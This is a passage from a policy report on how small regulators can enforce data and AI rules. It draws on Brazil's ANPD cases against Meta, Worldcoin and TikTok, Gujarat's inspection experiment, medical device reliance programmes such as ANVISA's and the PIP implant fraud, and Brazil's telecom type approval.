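The ANPD started work in November 2020 with 36 posts and no staff of its own, so it borrowed everyone from other public bodies, according to its *Relatório Anual Circunstanciado 2025* (2026). *Importância, planejamento, propostas e ações da Agência Nacional de Proteção de Dados*, by its first president, Ortunho Junior (2025), gives 50 staff in 2021 and 157 in 2025. But the agency's budget fell from R$38 million in 2022 to R$14 million in 2025, when the budget of Brazil's telecom regulator was 20 times as large. Staff turnover at the ANPD was 27.6%, within its target of below 35%.

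The government has since authorised 213 temporary staff and created 200 permanent posts for specialists. In May 2026 the agency was still asking for the public exam it needed to fill the permanent posts, according to MLex's *Brazil data agency seeks to hold public service exam* (2026). Its workload had already grown by then, because it began enforcing a law on children's online safety in September 2025.

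### What happens to 9,629 complaints

In July 2024 the agency put a simpler complaint form on the government's main website. Complaints rose from 616 in the first half of that year to 3,413 in the second half. Mendes, Mendonça and colleagues (2025), in *3º Relatório de Ciclo de Monitoramento*, count 9,629 complaints and 723 incident reports between July 2023 and June 2025. In those two years the agency opened three sanction proceedings and 35 inspection cases, or one for every 275 complaints.

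The ANPD looks for patterns in complaints and uses them to plan inspections. In a 2026 reply to a request for information, its staff wrote that they do not analyse the merits of complaints. People who complained are often unhappy about this, but it is a sensible way to use a small staff. For example, the agency received 161 valid complaints about blocks of flats, mostly about compulsory biometric checks, security cameras and missing privacy policies. An official who handled each complaint separately might never have noticed that they had anything in common.

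The agency's staff forwarded 1,508 complaints to the organisations concerned, and 427 (28%) got no reply. Mendes and colleagues say the agency may take a failure to reply into account when it chooses whom to inspect.

In mid-2026 the agency finished the first phase of a check on whether 56 public bodies and companies had appointed a data protection officer and given the public a way to contact them. TozziniFreire's *Progress on ANPD's enforcement agenda over eight years of LGPD* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that 27 complied, eight still had something to correct and 21 did not reply. According to TeleSíntese's *ANPD avalia abrir processos sancionadores contra 21 entidades* (2026), Google and the food delivery company iFood were among those that still had corrections to make. The agency passed the 21 names to its sanctions unit. It needed no engineers to identify them, but this kind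 of check cannot detect a poor model at a firm that does reply.

### Sanctions that take 20 months

By mid-2025 Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, had opened 18 sanction proceedings and imposed eight sanctions, according to TozziniFreire's *Dois anos de fiscalização e aplicação de sanções pela ANPD*. Ortunho Junior gave a total of six that December, so the two totals probably cover different things. The only fine was R$14,400 (about US$3,000), imposed on Telekall, a small private company.

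The other seven cases involved public bodies and ended in warnings, orders to correct a fault or orders to publish the breach. In three of them, the body had not supplied an impact assessment when the agency asked for one, the kind of breach that is easy to prove in Brazil too.

Even these cases were slow. The agency took an average of 474 days to decide the cases it finished in 2023 and 609 days for those it finished in 2024, and it finished none in 2025. According to Queiroz's *Coronel Ortunho se despede da ANPD* (2026), 28 proceedings, 78% of the total, were pending when Ortunho Junior left in November 2026.

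A lender that deployed a faulty scoring model could therefore expect to use it for well over a year before any sanction, and many firms replace a model sooner than that. More staff would shorten the wait, but the agency's cases got slower between 2021 and 2025 even though it tripled its staff.

### Meta: an order within a week

Stop orders have been much faster. Meta's new privacy policy, which allowed it to train AI on personal data from its platforms, took effect in Brazil on 26 June 2024, according to Azevedo Sette's *AI and Personal Data*. Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, suspended the policy on 2 July and threatened to fine Meta R$50,000 for each day it failed to comply (date and amount from Digital Policy Alert's *Issued preventive measures in ANPD investigation into Meta's privacy policy*).

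The order covered all of Meta's products and protected people who did not use them. According to the law firm Campos Thomaz (2024), Meta had to file a version of the policy without the section on AI training and submit a signed declaration that it had stopped using the data for this purpose in Brazil.

The agency lifted the suspension on 30 August, 59 days after imposing it. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Announced suspension of preventive measures and approval of compliance plan*, Meta agreed to notify Facebook and Instagram users, explain the training more clearly and tell people about their right to object. Mendes and colleagues add that the agency's orders stopped the use of children's data to train generative AI. Meta could otherwise resume training on Brazilians' data under the new terms.

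The agency's lawyers could do most of this work by reading a privacy policy. The daily fine of about US$9,000 can hardly have worried Meta, which probably cared more about its legal position and its business in Brazil. But the agency could not easily check Meta's signed declaration against training runs on servers abroad. If the declaration had been false, the agency would have needed a whistleblower or a leak to find out.

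### Worldcoin: four decisions in nine months

The agency opened a case on the iris-scanning project Worldcoin, now called World, on 11 November 2024. On 23 January 2025 it ordered Tools for Humanity to stop paying Brazilians for scans, but it did not ban the scans. *Voto nº 19/2025/DIR-AS/CD* (Sabbat, 2025), a written vote by one of the agency's directors, gives the full history.

The company appealed on 27 January, and the agency suspended its order while it considered the appeal. The board rejected the appeal on 10 February. The company had asked for 45 more days to change its app, according to CriptoFácil, but the board refused because the company could postpone new appointments. MLex's *Tools for Humanity temporarily pauses biometric data collection in Brazil* (2025) reports that the company paused scanning in Brazil on 11 February.

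The company then tried to resume the payments. In March it proposed to justify the scans as fraud prevention, which would not require consent, and the board refused. In May it proposed a referral scheme that would not pay people for their own scans. Users could invite friends 24 hours after being scanned, and would earn cryptocurrency when those friends had their eyes scanned too.

The agency's enforcement staff thought the scheme complied with the order because it broke the direct link between a person's scan and the payment. Sabbat disagreed because each payment would still depend on a new scan. The president and another director voted with him on 1 August, and the ban on payments remained in force.

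The board was right to look at where the money went, which it could do without a computer scientist. The agency had still not decided whether the company's method of anonymizing the scans was adequate, a question that does need technical staff. Sabbat complained that the company's repeated requests were slowing down the main investigation, so a firm can gain time on the hardest question even if every request fails.

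### Fines announced and fines paid

On 25 August 2026 the agency fined TikTok R$153.7 million over its handling of children's data, more than 10,000 times the Telekall fine. According to ANPD (2026), TikTok's owner, ByteDance, also agreed to a plan to correct the faults. Ávila (2026), in *Como a multa de R$ 14 mil à Telekall escalou*, argues that such sums turn data protection from a compliance matter into a financial one. That depends on firms paying, and the announcement does not show that TikTok has paid. The company had ten working days to appeal, according to O Dia's *Agência multa TikTok em R$ 153,7 milhões por falha na proteção* (2026).

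The best-known fines issued by South Africa's Information Regulator are against government departments. In July 2023 it fined the justice department R5 million for failing to prove, as ordered after a ransomware attack, that it had renewed its licences for antivirus and other security software. An official could check for such proof without technical skill. It is unclear whether the department paid, and a payment would only have moved money from one public account to another. In December 2024 the regulator fined the education department the same amount over the publication of school-leaving results in newspapers, but the department went to court and won.

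Nigerian regulators have announced far larger fines. The country's competition authority fined Meta US$220 million in 2024, and its data protection commission fined Meta another US$32.8 million in 2025. The commission's case ended in a settlement, and WeeTracker's *Africa Data Watchdogs Hand Down Fines, Prison Terms As Enforcement Ramps Up* (2026) reports some dissatisfaction with its terms. The commission also fined the broadcaster MultiChoice about US$500,000.

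The commission's total income by February 2026 was 7.2 billion naira, or about US$5 million. It therefore cannot include the original US$32.8 million, though it could include MultiChoice's fine. Money paid directly to the treasury would not appear in that total.

Regulators should publish how much they collect in fines as well as the fines they announce. Kenya's data protection office comes close to this with its audited accounts.

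### Extra inspections in Gujarat

A small regulator also has to decide how to use its inspectors. The best evidence comes from an experiment on factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published in *Econometrica* in 2018 as *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*.

The researchers worked with the state's environmental regulator and a sample of 960 factories. They chose half at random and roughly doubled how often inspectors visited them. The regulator could not choose where the extra visits went, but it continued to pick the targets of its ordinary inspections.

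The extra visits led to many more citations for violations, but the factories barely improved their compliance and their average pollution did not fall measurably. The random visits found fewer of the extreme polluters than the regulator's own visits. Since the regulator kept its costly penalties mostly for extreme polluters, a typical factory had little to fear from another visit.

The researchers then modeled how the regulator chose its targets. They estimated that half of the factories got less than one visit a year, while the dirtiest might get ten. In the model, visits chosen by the regulator cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits. The threefold figure is less certain than the experimental result because it depends on the model's assumptions.

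Based on this finding, a small AI regulator with competent staff could achieve as much with 20 well-chosen inspections as with 60 random ones. But AI inspectors may not be able to choose as well. Pollution inspectors have past readings and know which industries pollute heavily, while a new AI regulator has little comparable information. Even in Gujarat, the researchers judged the regulator's information to be poor.

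A scoring exercise at Brazil's data protection agency shows how hard it is to set priorities this way. Its departments scored 16 possible topics for 2026 and 2027 on probability, seriousness and timeliness, with a maximum score of 125 (ANPD, 2025). Seven topics, including AI, children's data and blockchain, got the maximum. With nearly half the topics tied for first place, the scores do little to help an inspector choose between two banks.

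A few random inspections are still worth making, to check the regulator's choice of targets and to keep the other firms a little nervous.

### Harms that victims cannot see

Complaints work badly for harms that people don't know about. The agency in Brazil sorted its valid complaints from 2023 to 2025 into 23 types. Exposure of personal data came first, with 1,013 complaints. Difficulty in getting a decision reviewed came last, although banks, lenders and card companies were the most criticised sector. This is probably because the people Brazilian lenders refuse don't know that a model was involved or that they can ask for a review, rather than because the lenders make almost no bad automated decisions.

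Officials can also mistake a lack of complaints for evidence of safety. The agency monitored Meta's social network Threads by waiting for complaints, received none in a year and closed the file. Mendes and colleagues treat the absence of complaints as a sign that there were no specific problems. An agency using the same method would clear the lender that refuses reliable traders.

A law can require lenders to tell people when a model has refused them and how to challenge the decision. The regulator can also ask the largest lenders for refusal rates by occupation every year. A high refusal rate for traders does not prove that the model is wrong, since traders may default more often. To find out, the regulator could have the lender give small loans to 100 refused traders picked at random and count how many repay. One analyst could design this test, and the lender would pay for it.

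### Harms that nobody can undo

By the time of the order against Worldcoin, more than 400,000 people had queued in São Paulo to have their irises scanned in exchange for about R$600 each, according to A Gazeta do Amapá. If they came at a steady rate from the day the agency opened its case, that was about 5,400 people a day, and some 80,000 would have come in the 15 days between the company's appeal and its pause. *I sold my iris; now what?* (Global Voices, 2025) reports that users then had trouble with the app that held their cryptocurrency. The order ended the payments but did not deal with scans the company had already taken, whereas a Kenyan judge later ordered the company to delete such scans.

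Faster orders help, and lawmakers could provide that an appeal does not suspend an order about biometric data. But an order cannot undo the misuse of iris data, and people cannot change their irises. Uses that can do permanent damage should therefore be among the few that require approval before deployment.

### When the offender is the state

Brazil's data protection agency, the ANPD, cannot legally fine public bodies, so it can only warn them, publicize violations and order them to stop. Its case against the state of Paraná, which used facial recognition in public schools, will test how well these measures work. Queiroz (2026), in *Paraná pode ser punido pela ANPD em meio à privatização da Celepar*, reports that a 52-page technical note identified five irregularities. The state had no adequate legal basis, could not show that the system was secure and had no proof that it brought any benefit.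 Its education department had also obstructed the investigation.

Most of these findings concern what the state failed to show, so the agency did not have to prove that the software misidentifies children. A regulator with few engineers can accomplish a lot by putting the burden of proof on the deployer.

Other public institutions can provide enforcement power that the agency lacks. Brazil's federal audit court, which can fine officials personally, found that a large share of the public bodies it audited were breaking the data protection law. According to TozziniFreire, this audit helped prompt the check on the 56 organisations. Courts can also help, as they did against Kenya's identity scheme.

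### Foreign providers with nothing to seize

A fine has little effect on a company with no office, staff or bank account in the country. Large firms usually have some presence there that authorities can act against. In a case before TRF3, a Brazilian federal court, the plaintiffs sued WhatsApp's US company through its majority shareholder, which has an office in Brazil. They asked for a fine of at least R$200,000 for each day that WhatsApp disobeyed an order to stop certain data sharing. Nigeria's telecom regulator could fine the operator MTN because MTN had a network and a licence in Nigeria.

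If a firm has no such ties, the regulator can act on the local organizations that connect it to customers. It can order a bank to stop using a foreign scoring model or a school to drop a foreign tutoring service. Courts can also order telecom companies to block a site. Brazil's Supreme Court blocked the social network X this way in August 2024 and restored access in October, after X appointed a legal representative and paid its fines. Few regulators have the power to order a block, and blocking also harms users who did nothing wrong.

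None of this works well against a free app that people download themselves and that has too few users to justify a national block. An app store may agree to remove the app, but its developer can publish it again under another name. A regulator can warn the public but will probably achieve little else.

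## Relying on foreign approvals: the record of medical device regulators

Much of the AI used in a middle-income country comes from abroad, where a regulator with more staff may already have examined it. Relying on that regulator's work would save a small office a great deal of effort. Medical device regulators have relied on each other's work for years, for products ranging from pregnancy tests to pacemakers, and their record shows how much effort this saves and how it can fail.

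### Reliance, recognition and shared audits

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) brings together device regulators from countries such as the United States, Japan and Brazil. Its *Playbook for Medical Device Regulatory Reliance Programs* (2026) distinguishes three practices. Under reliance, a regulator gives significant weight to a foreign assessment but makes its own decision and remains responsible for it. Under recognition, it accepts the foreign decision with little or no review. Regulators can also share a task, and the best-known example is the Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP), a shared factory audit.

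Under the Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP), an auditing organisation inspects a manufacturer once on behalf of Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States. The five regulators jointly approve these organisations and reassess them every year. The audit covers how the manufacturer manages design, production and complaints. It does not show, for example, that a particular pump delivers the right dose, so regulators need separate evidence about the device.

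Brazil's health regulator, ANVISA, uses the audits in two ways. Before a factory gets its first Brazilian certificate, an ANVISA inspector reads the audit report and checks that the report covers all of Brazil's requirements, according to Geyer (2024), in *Anvisa*. Since January 2024, a manufacturer has needed only its MDSAP certificate to renew a Brazilian certificate. The first practice is reliance, and the second is close to recognition. In 2017, ANVISA based 38 factory certificates on shared audits, under 5% of the total. In 2025, it based 659 certificates on shared audits, or 59%, according to Morais (2026), in *Regulatory Updates*.

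### One device, from application to recall

In Brazil, ANVISA's *Normative Instruction* (2024) sets out a faster review for medical devices in the two highest risk classes if Australia, Canada, Japan or the United States has already approved them.

ANVISA first checks how the foreign regulator granted its approval, and does not accept the approval if that regulator relied on another regulator's review. Australia can accept European certificates, so without this rule a device could enter Australia on a European certificate and then Brazil on the Australian approval, without a full review by either country.

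ANVISA also requires the pump to be "essentially identical" to the approved one, with the same composition, manufacturer, production process, intended use and study results. The manufacturer signs a declaration to this effect and files the foreign approval and instructions for use. If the Canadian instructions cover adults and the Brazilian application adds newborn babies, an official can see the difference by comparing the two documents, but they would not show that the factory had switched to a cheaper motor. ANVISA can cancel the authorisation for a false declaration only after someone discovers that it is false.

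A device sold locally may differ from the version a foreign regulator approved. According to APACMed's *From Concept To Practice*, an industry association's account of a regulators' workshop in Bangkok in December 2025, the difference matters only if it would change the basis for the foreign regulator's decision. A new dosing algorithm would change it and needs a local review, while a new label colour would not.

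Officials then read the foreign evidence. An approval letter shows only that the pump passed, whereas the assessment report also describes the tests and the patients. Regulators often treat full reports as confidential, so a relying country may need an agreement to see them. The World Health Organization (WHO) offers such agreements for diagnostic tests it has assessed itself, and shares its findings with participating regulators. By March 2026 there were 41 agreements, and the median registration time was 71 days, according to Prat (2026), in *World Health Organization Update*.

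The regulator can also add local conditions. APACMed reports that Australia has accepted foreign certificates but narrowed the intended use, and has required manufacturers to collect long-term data. For our pump, a country with frequent power cuts might ask for a longer battery test.

After approval, the regulator needs to hear about design changes, recalls and withdrawals. A manufacturer may update a pump in Canada and leave the old version on sale in Brazil, and after a few years the two countries have different pumps under the same name. IMDRF advises regulators to decide in advance whether a device withdrawn abroad can stay in the programme. At the Bangkok workshop, regulators called the post-approval stage the least developed part of reliance.

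### Which regulators to trust

In December 2024, WHO published a tool for benchmarking medical device regulators. Assessors use 250 detailed indicators, covering areas such as market approval, inspections, laboratories and clinical trials, to place a regulator at one of four maturity levels. Sillo (2025), in *WHO Regulatory Updates*, describes level 3 as a stable, well-functioning and integrated system, and level 4 as advanced. Of the 250 indicators, 121 belong to level 3.

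WHO formally benchmarked Nigeria in November 2024. In March 2026, Singapore became the first country to reach level 4 for devices (BioSpectrum Asia, *Singapore sets global first by reaching WHO’s highest classification*, 2026).

The tool is better at showing whether a regulator deserves trust than whether it relies on others well. According to slides in Wong and Cavanaugh (2026), *Day 1 IMDRF Industry Joint Workshop*, only eight indicators concern reliance, and most of those cover whether the law permits it. A regulator could satisfy them without ever catching a false declaration that a device is the same as the one approved abroad.

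In July 2026 WHO also published an interim list of 12 authorities that others may rely on for devices (WHO, 2026). It includes the United States, the European network, Japan, China, Russia and Brazil. WHO combined the authorities its own testing programme already recognised with the members of IMDRF's management committee. That is a more modest basis than the demonstrated effective oversight described in *WHO announces first global list of medical device regulators* (Eglovitch, 2026). The full performance evaluations come later, and the interim status lasts five years. WHO also leaves responsibility for using the list with its users.

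A small regulator can still save time with such a list, because it doesn't have to study 12 foreign systems from scratch. It should treat the listed regulators as candidates and look at a few assessment reports from each. Brazil is on the list, for example, but its device office is short of staff.

### Brazil: faster reviews, but a longer queue

ANVISA's faster route opened in June 2024. Geyer reports that the first 15 reviews took about 80% less time than ordinary ones, and that reviewers did not have to ask the applicants any questions. These were probably easy cases, since firms with complete files and unchanged products had the most reason to apply first.

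Emergo by UL, a consultancy that handles such applications for manufacturers, found that total approval times fell by only about 20%. This is consistent with an 80% cut in review time, because an application that uses the foreign approval keeps its ordinary place in the queue. If both figures are right, review took up only a quarter of the original wait, and the rest was mostly queueing.

By February 2026 ANVISA had received 485 requests, which made up 14.1% of all submissions. It had decided 275 of them and approved 258. The previous September, Cunha (2025) reported 382 requests, or 15.5% of submissions. Only about one in ten of the submissions made between those dates therefore used the route.

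Levy, Pinheiro and Loh (2026), also of Emergo, report in *Regulatory Reliance Authorizations* that, according to ANVISA, some firms don't use reliance because they don't know the rules, doubt the benefit or prefer the process they are used to. The use approved abroad also often differs from the use the firm wants in Brazil. Until recently, ANVISA rejected a reliance request if the file needed any correction, and sent the application back to wait another one to three months. It now lets some applicants fix a specific point within 30 days while the same reviewer keeps the file.

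ANVISA wants 30% of submissions to use the route. If 14.1% of files need 80% less work and are otherwise typical, total review work falls by roughly 11%. Morais reports that submissions grow by about 6% a year, so two years of growth would cancel that saving. If 30% of submissions used the route, the work would fall by roughly 24%, enough to offset nearly five years of growth.

Meanwhile, the number of reviewers has fallen while the backlog and waiting time have grown. Since October 2025, ANVISA has also tried to reduce delays by reviewing similar applications from one manufacturer together and settling questions in a single video call instead of a series of formal letters. A small AI office could copy this at no cost, for instance by reviewing all versions of one company's hiring software at once.

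Foreign approvals do not reduce the work that begins after a device goes on sale. According to ANVISA's *2025 Annual Activity Report* (2026), the agency received 25,277 reports of problems with devices in 2025, including 184 that involved deaths. It confirmed that the device caused the death in one of those cases. It also published 348 safety alerts, made 18 investigative inspections of device firms and opened eight sanction proceedings. The agency's 1,508 employees also oversee medicines, food, pesticides and much else.

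### South Africa, Mexico and India

South Africa relies on foreign regulators more than Brazil does. Its health products authority, SAHPRA, has licensed the companies that make, import and distribute devices, but has not registered most devices individually. For higher-risk devices, it has asked companies for proof of approval elsewhere, such as in the EU, the United States or Brazil. This lets a small staff cover a large market, but the regulator learns little about each device.

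SAHPRA's best-known figures on approval speed are for medicines. The agency inherited about 16,000 pending applications when it replaced an older council in 2018. Lerato Moeti and colleagues found that the median approval time for generic medicines was 2,092 days under the old process and 511 days in a later pilot that matched the depth of review to each application's risk. The reduction came largely from reviewing low-risk applications less closely, so it can't be credited to foreign approvals.

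Mexico's regulator, COFEPRIS, has accepted US and Canadian device approvals as equivalent to its own since 2010. In 2025 it added Brazil's regulator, ANVISA, as a reference authority for approvals and inspections, so it now depends partly on an agency with a growing backlog. It is unclear how much time the Mexican route saves, or how often COFEPRIS has refused a device that had an accepted foreign approval.

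A parliamentary committee found in 2012 that India's Central Drugs Standard Control Organisation (CDSCO) had nine senior officials at its headquarters to handle about 20,000 applications a year for medicines and devices. Under rules that took effect in 2018, an importer can avoid a clinical study in India if the device is already on sale in the EU, the United States, Japan, Canada or Australia. This is sensible for a simple surgical tool, but if a device's results depend on the patient's body or the hospital's routine, the exemption lets the importer skip testing in Indian patients and hospitals, which a foreign regulator could not have done.

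India's regulator, CDSCO, responded late to problems found abroad with a hip implant. DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, withdrew its ASR hip from Australia in December 2009, after the national joint registry showed that unusually many patients needed a second operation. The company did not recall the hip worldwide until August 2010, and Indian surgeons could keep implanting it until then. CDSCO issued its own alert in December 2013, more than three years after the recall. A government committee later found that Indian surgeons had done about 4,700 operations with the implant and that some 3,600 of the patients could not be traced.

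By 2010, CDSCO needed the Australian registry's data on how the hip implant had performed in patients, and then a list of the Indian patients who had one. It would have learned nothing useful from an Australian approval.

### A European certificate for a false implant

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants around the world on the basis of a European certificate. From about 2001, it filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel described in its certification file. An estimated 300,000 to 400,000 women in about 65 countries received PIP implants.

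The German certifier TÜV Rheinland had examined PIP's quality system and design documents. Its auditors visited the factory eight times between November 1998 and November 2008, and announced every visit. PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before the auditors arrived. According to a 2017 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, the auditors never inspected the company's business records or ordered tests of the implants. Comparing purchase invoices with the number of implants sold could have exposed the fraud, because the company was not buying enough medical gel.

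The court held that EU law at the time did not generally oblige certifiers to make unannounced visits, test devices or look at business records. They had to act if they had evidence that a device might not comply. So TÜV Rheinland could follow the usual procedure for a decade and certify a product that did not match its own description. (PIP chose and paid its certifier, as manufacturers generally do in Europe.)

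French inspectors found the gel in March 2010, after surgeons had reported a rise in ruptures, and France took the implants off the market. The importing countries learned of the fraud from the French announcement. Brazil suspended sales within weeks. In 2012 it began requiring breast implants to be certified under its own national system, which included laboratory tests. It no longer relied on the foreign certificate to establish what was inside the product, the one fact that an importer could check for itself.

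The US Food and Drug Administration inspected PIP's factory in 2000, when the company wanted to keep selling saltwater-filled implants in America, and sent it a warning letter about serious manufacturing failures. The letter did not concern the silicone fraud, which came later. But it was public, and a country importing PIP's products could have used it as a reason to inspect some of them.

A small regulator reading PIP's file in 2005 would have seen the same false description of the gel and would probably have approved it, so the case does not prove that reliance is worse than local review. Local review would have helped only if it included a laboratory test. But reliance did spread the failure more widely, because one weak assessment opened dozens of markets.

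### Withdrawn in one country, on sale in another

Allergan's textured breast implants are another case like the ASR hip. Allergan stopped selling them in Europe in December 2018, when its French certifier did not renew their certificate. Canada suspended the licence in May 2019. In the United States the implants stayed on sale until July 2019, when the Food and Drug Administration asked for a recall because of their link to a rare cancer of the immune system, and Allergan withdrew them worldwide.

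The European certifier had acted because Allergan had not supplied documents it asked for. It had not ruled that the implants were dangerous, so other regulators could reasonably wait for more evidence. Countries can also weigh the same risk differently. A regulator that relies on foreign approvals needs to know the reason for a withdrawal, because a lapsed certificate, a commercial decision and a finding of harm call for different responses.

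Regulators have more trouble than they should learning that a device has been withdrawn abroad. WHO is building a worldwide database of safety notices from manufacturers and regulators, using software that already scans about 45,000 news sources for signs of disease outbreaks. Prat says that many regulators publish the notices as PDF files, which are hard for the software to find and combine. Until the database is ready, a small regulator can require importers to report any foreign recall within a few days and have a clerk check the websites of five or six large regulators every week.

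### Was the foreign assessor competent?

Relying on foreign approvals in this way would work for an AI regulator only if the foreign assessor was competent, the version used locally is the one that was assessed, its performance carries over to local people and conditions, and the regulator hears of later changes and can act on them.

The PIP case shows that a certifier's official designation does not guarantee a thorough assessment. There is even less evidence for judging whether foreign approvals of AI are reliable. WHO's benchmarking tool took years to develop and covers only health products, and nobody has yet benchmarked AI regulators in a comparable way. European certifiers also have no record yet under the AI Act.

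A regulator that relies on a foreign approval can still ask whether the assessor ran the model itself or read the provider's results, which data it used, and who chose that data. A report with these details is more useful than a certificate from a well-known assessor.

### Is it the same version?

ANVISA's definition of an identical device applies fairly well to software. The trained model, intended use, instructions and alarm threshold should all be the same. If a provider hands over the model file, an official can compute a short code from it, called a hash, and compare it with the hash in the foreign report. This check takes minutes and can detect a change to even one number in the model.

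When a model runs on the provider's own servers, the regulator sees only its answers. The regulator can still check for changes by keeping a secret set of test cases, say 500 loan applications, and submitting them every month. If the model approved 310 in January and 240 in February, something has changed, even if the version number is the same.

The same model can also behave differently in two places because users have configured it differently. Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that with Robot Laura, the Brazilian hospital warning system, each hospital's medical team negotiates which values of indicators such as oxygen and blood pressure trigger an alert. An approval based on one hospital's settings would provide little evidence of how the system would behave at a hospital with different settings.

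### Does performance carry over?

For AI, the weakest premise behind relying on a foreign approval is that the product will work as well for the local population as it did where it was approved. The same premise can fail for medical devices. Pulse oximeters, the clips that measure blood oxygen through a fingertip, had been sold in the United States for decades when Michael Sjoding and colleagues found in 2020 that they missed dangerously low oxygen in Black patients about three times as often as in white patients. The American assessor was competent and the device had not changed, but a regulator in Lagos that relied on the American approval would have accepted a device that worked worst for most of its population.

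Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe three academic audits of commercial services in India, two of face analysis and one of speech recognition. The services performed well on Western benchmarks but sharply worse on Indian faces and voices. For one of the audits, Gaurav Jain and Smriti Parsheera used photographs of Indian election candidates, which are cheap to collect and already labelled with the candidate's sex. Errors in the labels of test data can distort the results, a problem raised in the speech audit, so a regulator that does a local test badly may blame a good product.

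Performance can also vary within one hospital. Eticas's audit of Robot Laura compared groups of patients, not countries. The system is designed to predict about twice as many deaths as occur, so that it misses fewer patients. Among women aged 18 to 39, it still missed patients at 1.43 times the reference rate, above the auditors' limit of 1.25. A country with a younger population than the one in the foreign test would therefore get a worse result than the test's overall figure, even if the model treated every patient in the same way.

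The same thing happens when a disease is rarer in the importing country than where the model was tested. Suppose a model reads chest scans for tuberculosis, catches 90% of cases and correctly clears 90% of healthy people. It was tested abroad in a specialist clinic where 200 of 1,000 patients had the disease. It caught 180 of them and raised 80 false alarms, so 69% of its alarms were right. The importing country uses it to screen the general public, where 20 people in 1,000 have the disease. There it catches 18 of them and raises 98 false alarms, so only 16% of its alarms are right, even though the model is unchanged and nobody filed false information.

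A device's performance can depend on local conditions as well as local people. In 2020 Emma Beede and colleagues at Google described how nurses in Thai clinics used the company's system for detecting diabetic eye disease. The system rejected 21% of the photographs as too poor to read, often because the rooms were not dark enough. Patients whose photographs were rejected had to travel to a specialist, even when their eyes looked healthy.

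The Thai experience also shows that performance sometimes carries over to another country. In a later study of more than 7,000 patients in Thailand, published in 2022, the same system was about 95% accurate, slightly better than the local specialists who checked its work. The regulator therefore needs a local test to find out whether a foreign model works, and that test is often small. If a model reportedly catches 90% of cases abroad but catches 70 of 100 confirmed local cases, its true local rate is probably between 60% and 78%, well below the reported figure. The provider can pay for the test, as long as the regulator or a local university picks the cases.

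Some models score groups that are entirely missing from their development data. The Latin American child-welfare model that Eticas audited had been trained and tested without 16- and 17-year-olds, yet it scored them every month. An official reading the foreign or national file can catch this fault without running any tests, by comparing the groups in the training data with the groups the system will be used on.

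### Will the regulator hear of changes, and can it act?

A provider can change an AI model overnight for every customer, whereas an implant stays the same after surgery. Some providers will fix a fault in Europe, where a regulator found it, and leave older versions running elsewhere. A relying country should therefore make its approval depend on the foreign one. If the foreign approval lapses or the provider changes the model, the provider should have to report it within days, and the local approval should end unless the local regulator renews it. Brazil does something similar with factory certificates. It extended them from two years to four, on condition that the manufacturer stays in the shared audit programme throughout.

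The regulator must also be able to find the users. India could not trace most of its hip implant patients, but a country with a working register of AI systems would know which hospitals to contact. Software is also easier to recall than a hip implant, because a hospital can switch it off the same day if it has kept a way to work without it.

A regulator that relies on foreign approvals can lose the skills it needs to use them. Singapore's experience suggests how to prevent this. According to APACMed, its regulator began by using foreign assessments in a few defined cases, and its staff kept reviewing selected parts of each file to learn how the foreign experts had reasoned. The regulator later moved staff from duplicated reviews to checks on devices already in use. Thailand, which is less wealthy, also started with a pilot of a few products and gradually expanded it. An AI office with three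 analysts could have one of them trace one foreign report back to its data each month.

### When there is no report to borrow

All of this assumes that someone independent has examined the system. That is often true for medical AI, because in Europe a notified body must assess much of the software that helps doctors diagnose or treat patients. A small regulator should probably start with medical AI. It can ask for the notified body's report, check that the version and intended use match its own case, and spend its own effort on a local test.

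Credit scoring, hiring and exam marking are different, because under the EU's rules the provider will assess most such systems itself. A lender's software supplier could show the regulator in Nairobi a European declaration of conformity, and the regulator might mistake the supplier's own claim for a foreign approval. The technical file behind the declaration would still be useful, and the regulator could require it as a condition of sale. But the regulator would have to review the file as a self-assessment that nobody else had checked.

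## Certification bodies and laboratories: the record of telecom regulators

When no independent foreign report exists, a regulator can require the provider to hire a laboratory and a certification body to examine the product. Telecom regulators in middle-income countries have done this for decades through type approval, which lets a company sell a model of equipment once a laboratory has tested samples of it. Private examiners do most of the technical work, but the state still has a lot of work to do.

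### One router, from the standard to the shop

Brazil's telecom regulator, Anatel, sets technical requirements for each family of products. According to its *Combate à Pirataria* (2025), these follow the standards of international bodies such as the International Telecommunication Union. For a Wi-Fi router, they include limits on the strength of the radio signal and the frequencies it may use. *Riscos dos Produtos Não Homologados* (Sanches, 2025), a student paper that Anatel published, says other tests cover electric shock, overheating and, for some products, cybersecurity.

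The company sends samples to a laboratory it chooses from those Anatel recognises. It also hires a private certification body that Anatel has designated. The certifier manages the process, reviews the laboratory's measurements and issues a certificate of conformity. The company pays both the laboratory and the certifier, which gives them a reason to please it. Self-assessment is rare and mostly covers handmade equipment and items that people import for their own use.

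Anatel then gives the final approval. Its officials check that the certifier followed the rules and that the applicant can take responsibility for the router in Brazil. At this stage they review documents and do not test the router. The approved model gets a 12-digit code, which the manufacturer or its Brazilian representative must put on the product. Inspectors who find the router in a shop or warehouse can look up the code.

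Private firms can therefore do the measuring and reviewing, and the state can even let them issue approvals, as the United States does. But the state has to set the limits, decide who may test, and seize goods that break the rules. A laboratory has no power over companies that never submit their products for testing, and those companies turned out to be Brazil's main problem.

### Brazil: eight million unapproved products

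Between 2012 and 2017, Anatel's inspectors followed up about 82 complaints of unapproved equipment a year, mostly by visiting shops. They seized a few hundred items a year. In 2017 an association of Brazilian manufacturers gave Anatel a study concluding that about 70% of the equipment used by small internet providers had no approval. The manufacturers competed with that equipment, so they had a reason to overestimate, but the study helped change how Anatel worked.

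From 2018, inspectors concentrated on the importers, distributors and factories that supply the shops. They removed about 164,000 products that year without help from other agencies. The biggest increase came in 2021, when Anatel began working with customs officers at several ports and the running total rose from about 930,000 products to 4.5 million.

By 2025, inspectors had examined 11.8 million products and removed 8.05 million, or 68%. About 71% of the removed products came from customs operations at ports. Anatel's *Relatório de Atividades no Combate à Pirataria* gives the same totals for 23 October 2025 as the agency had published for late July. Inspectors had just moved to a new recording system, so the true totals were probably higher.

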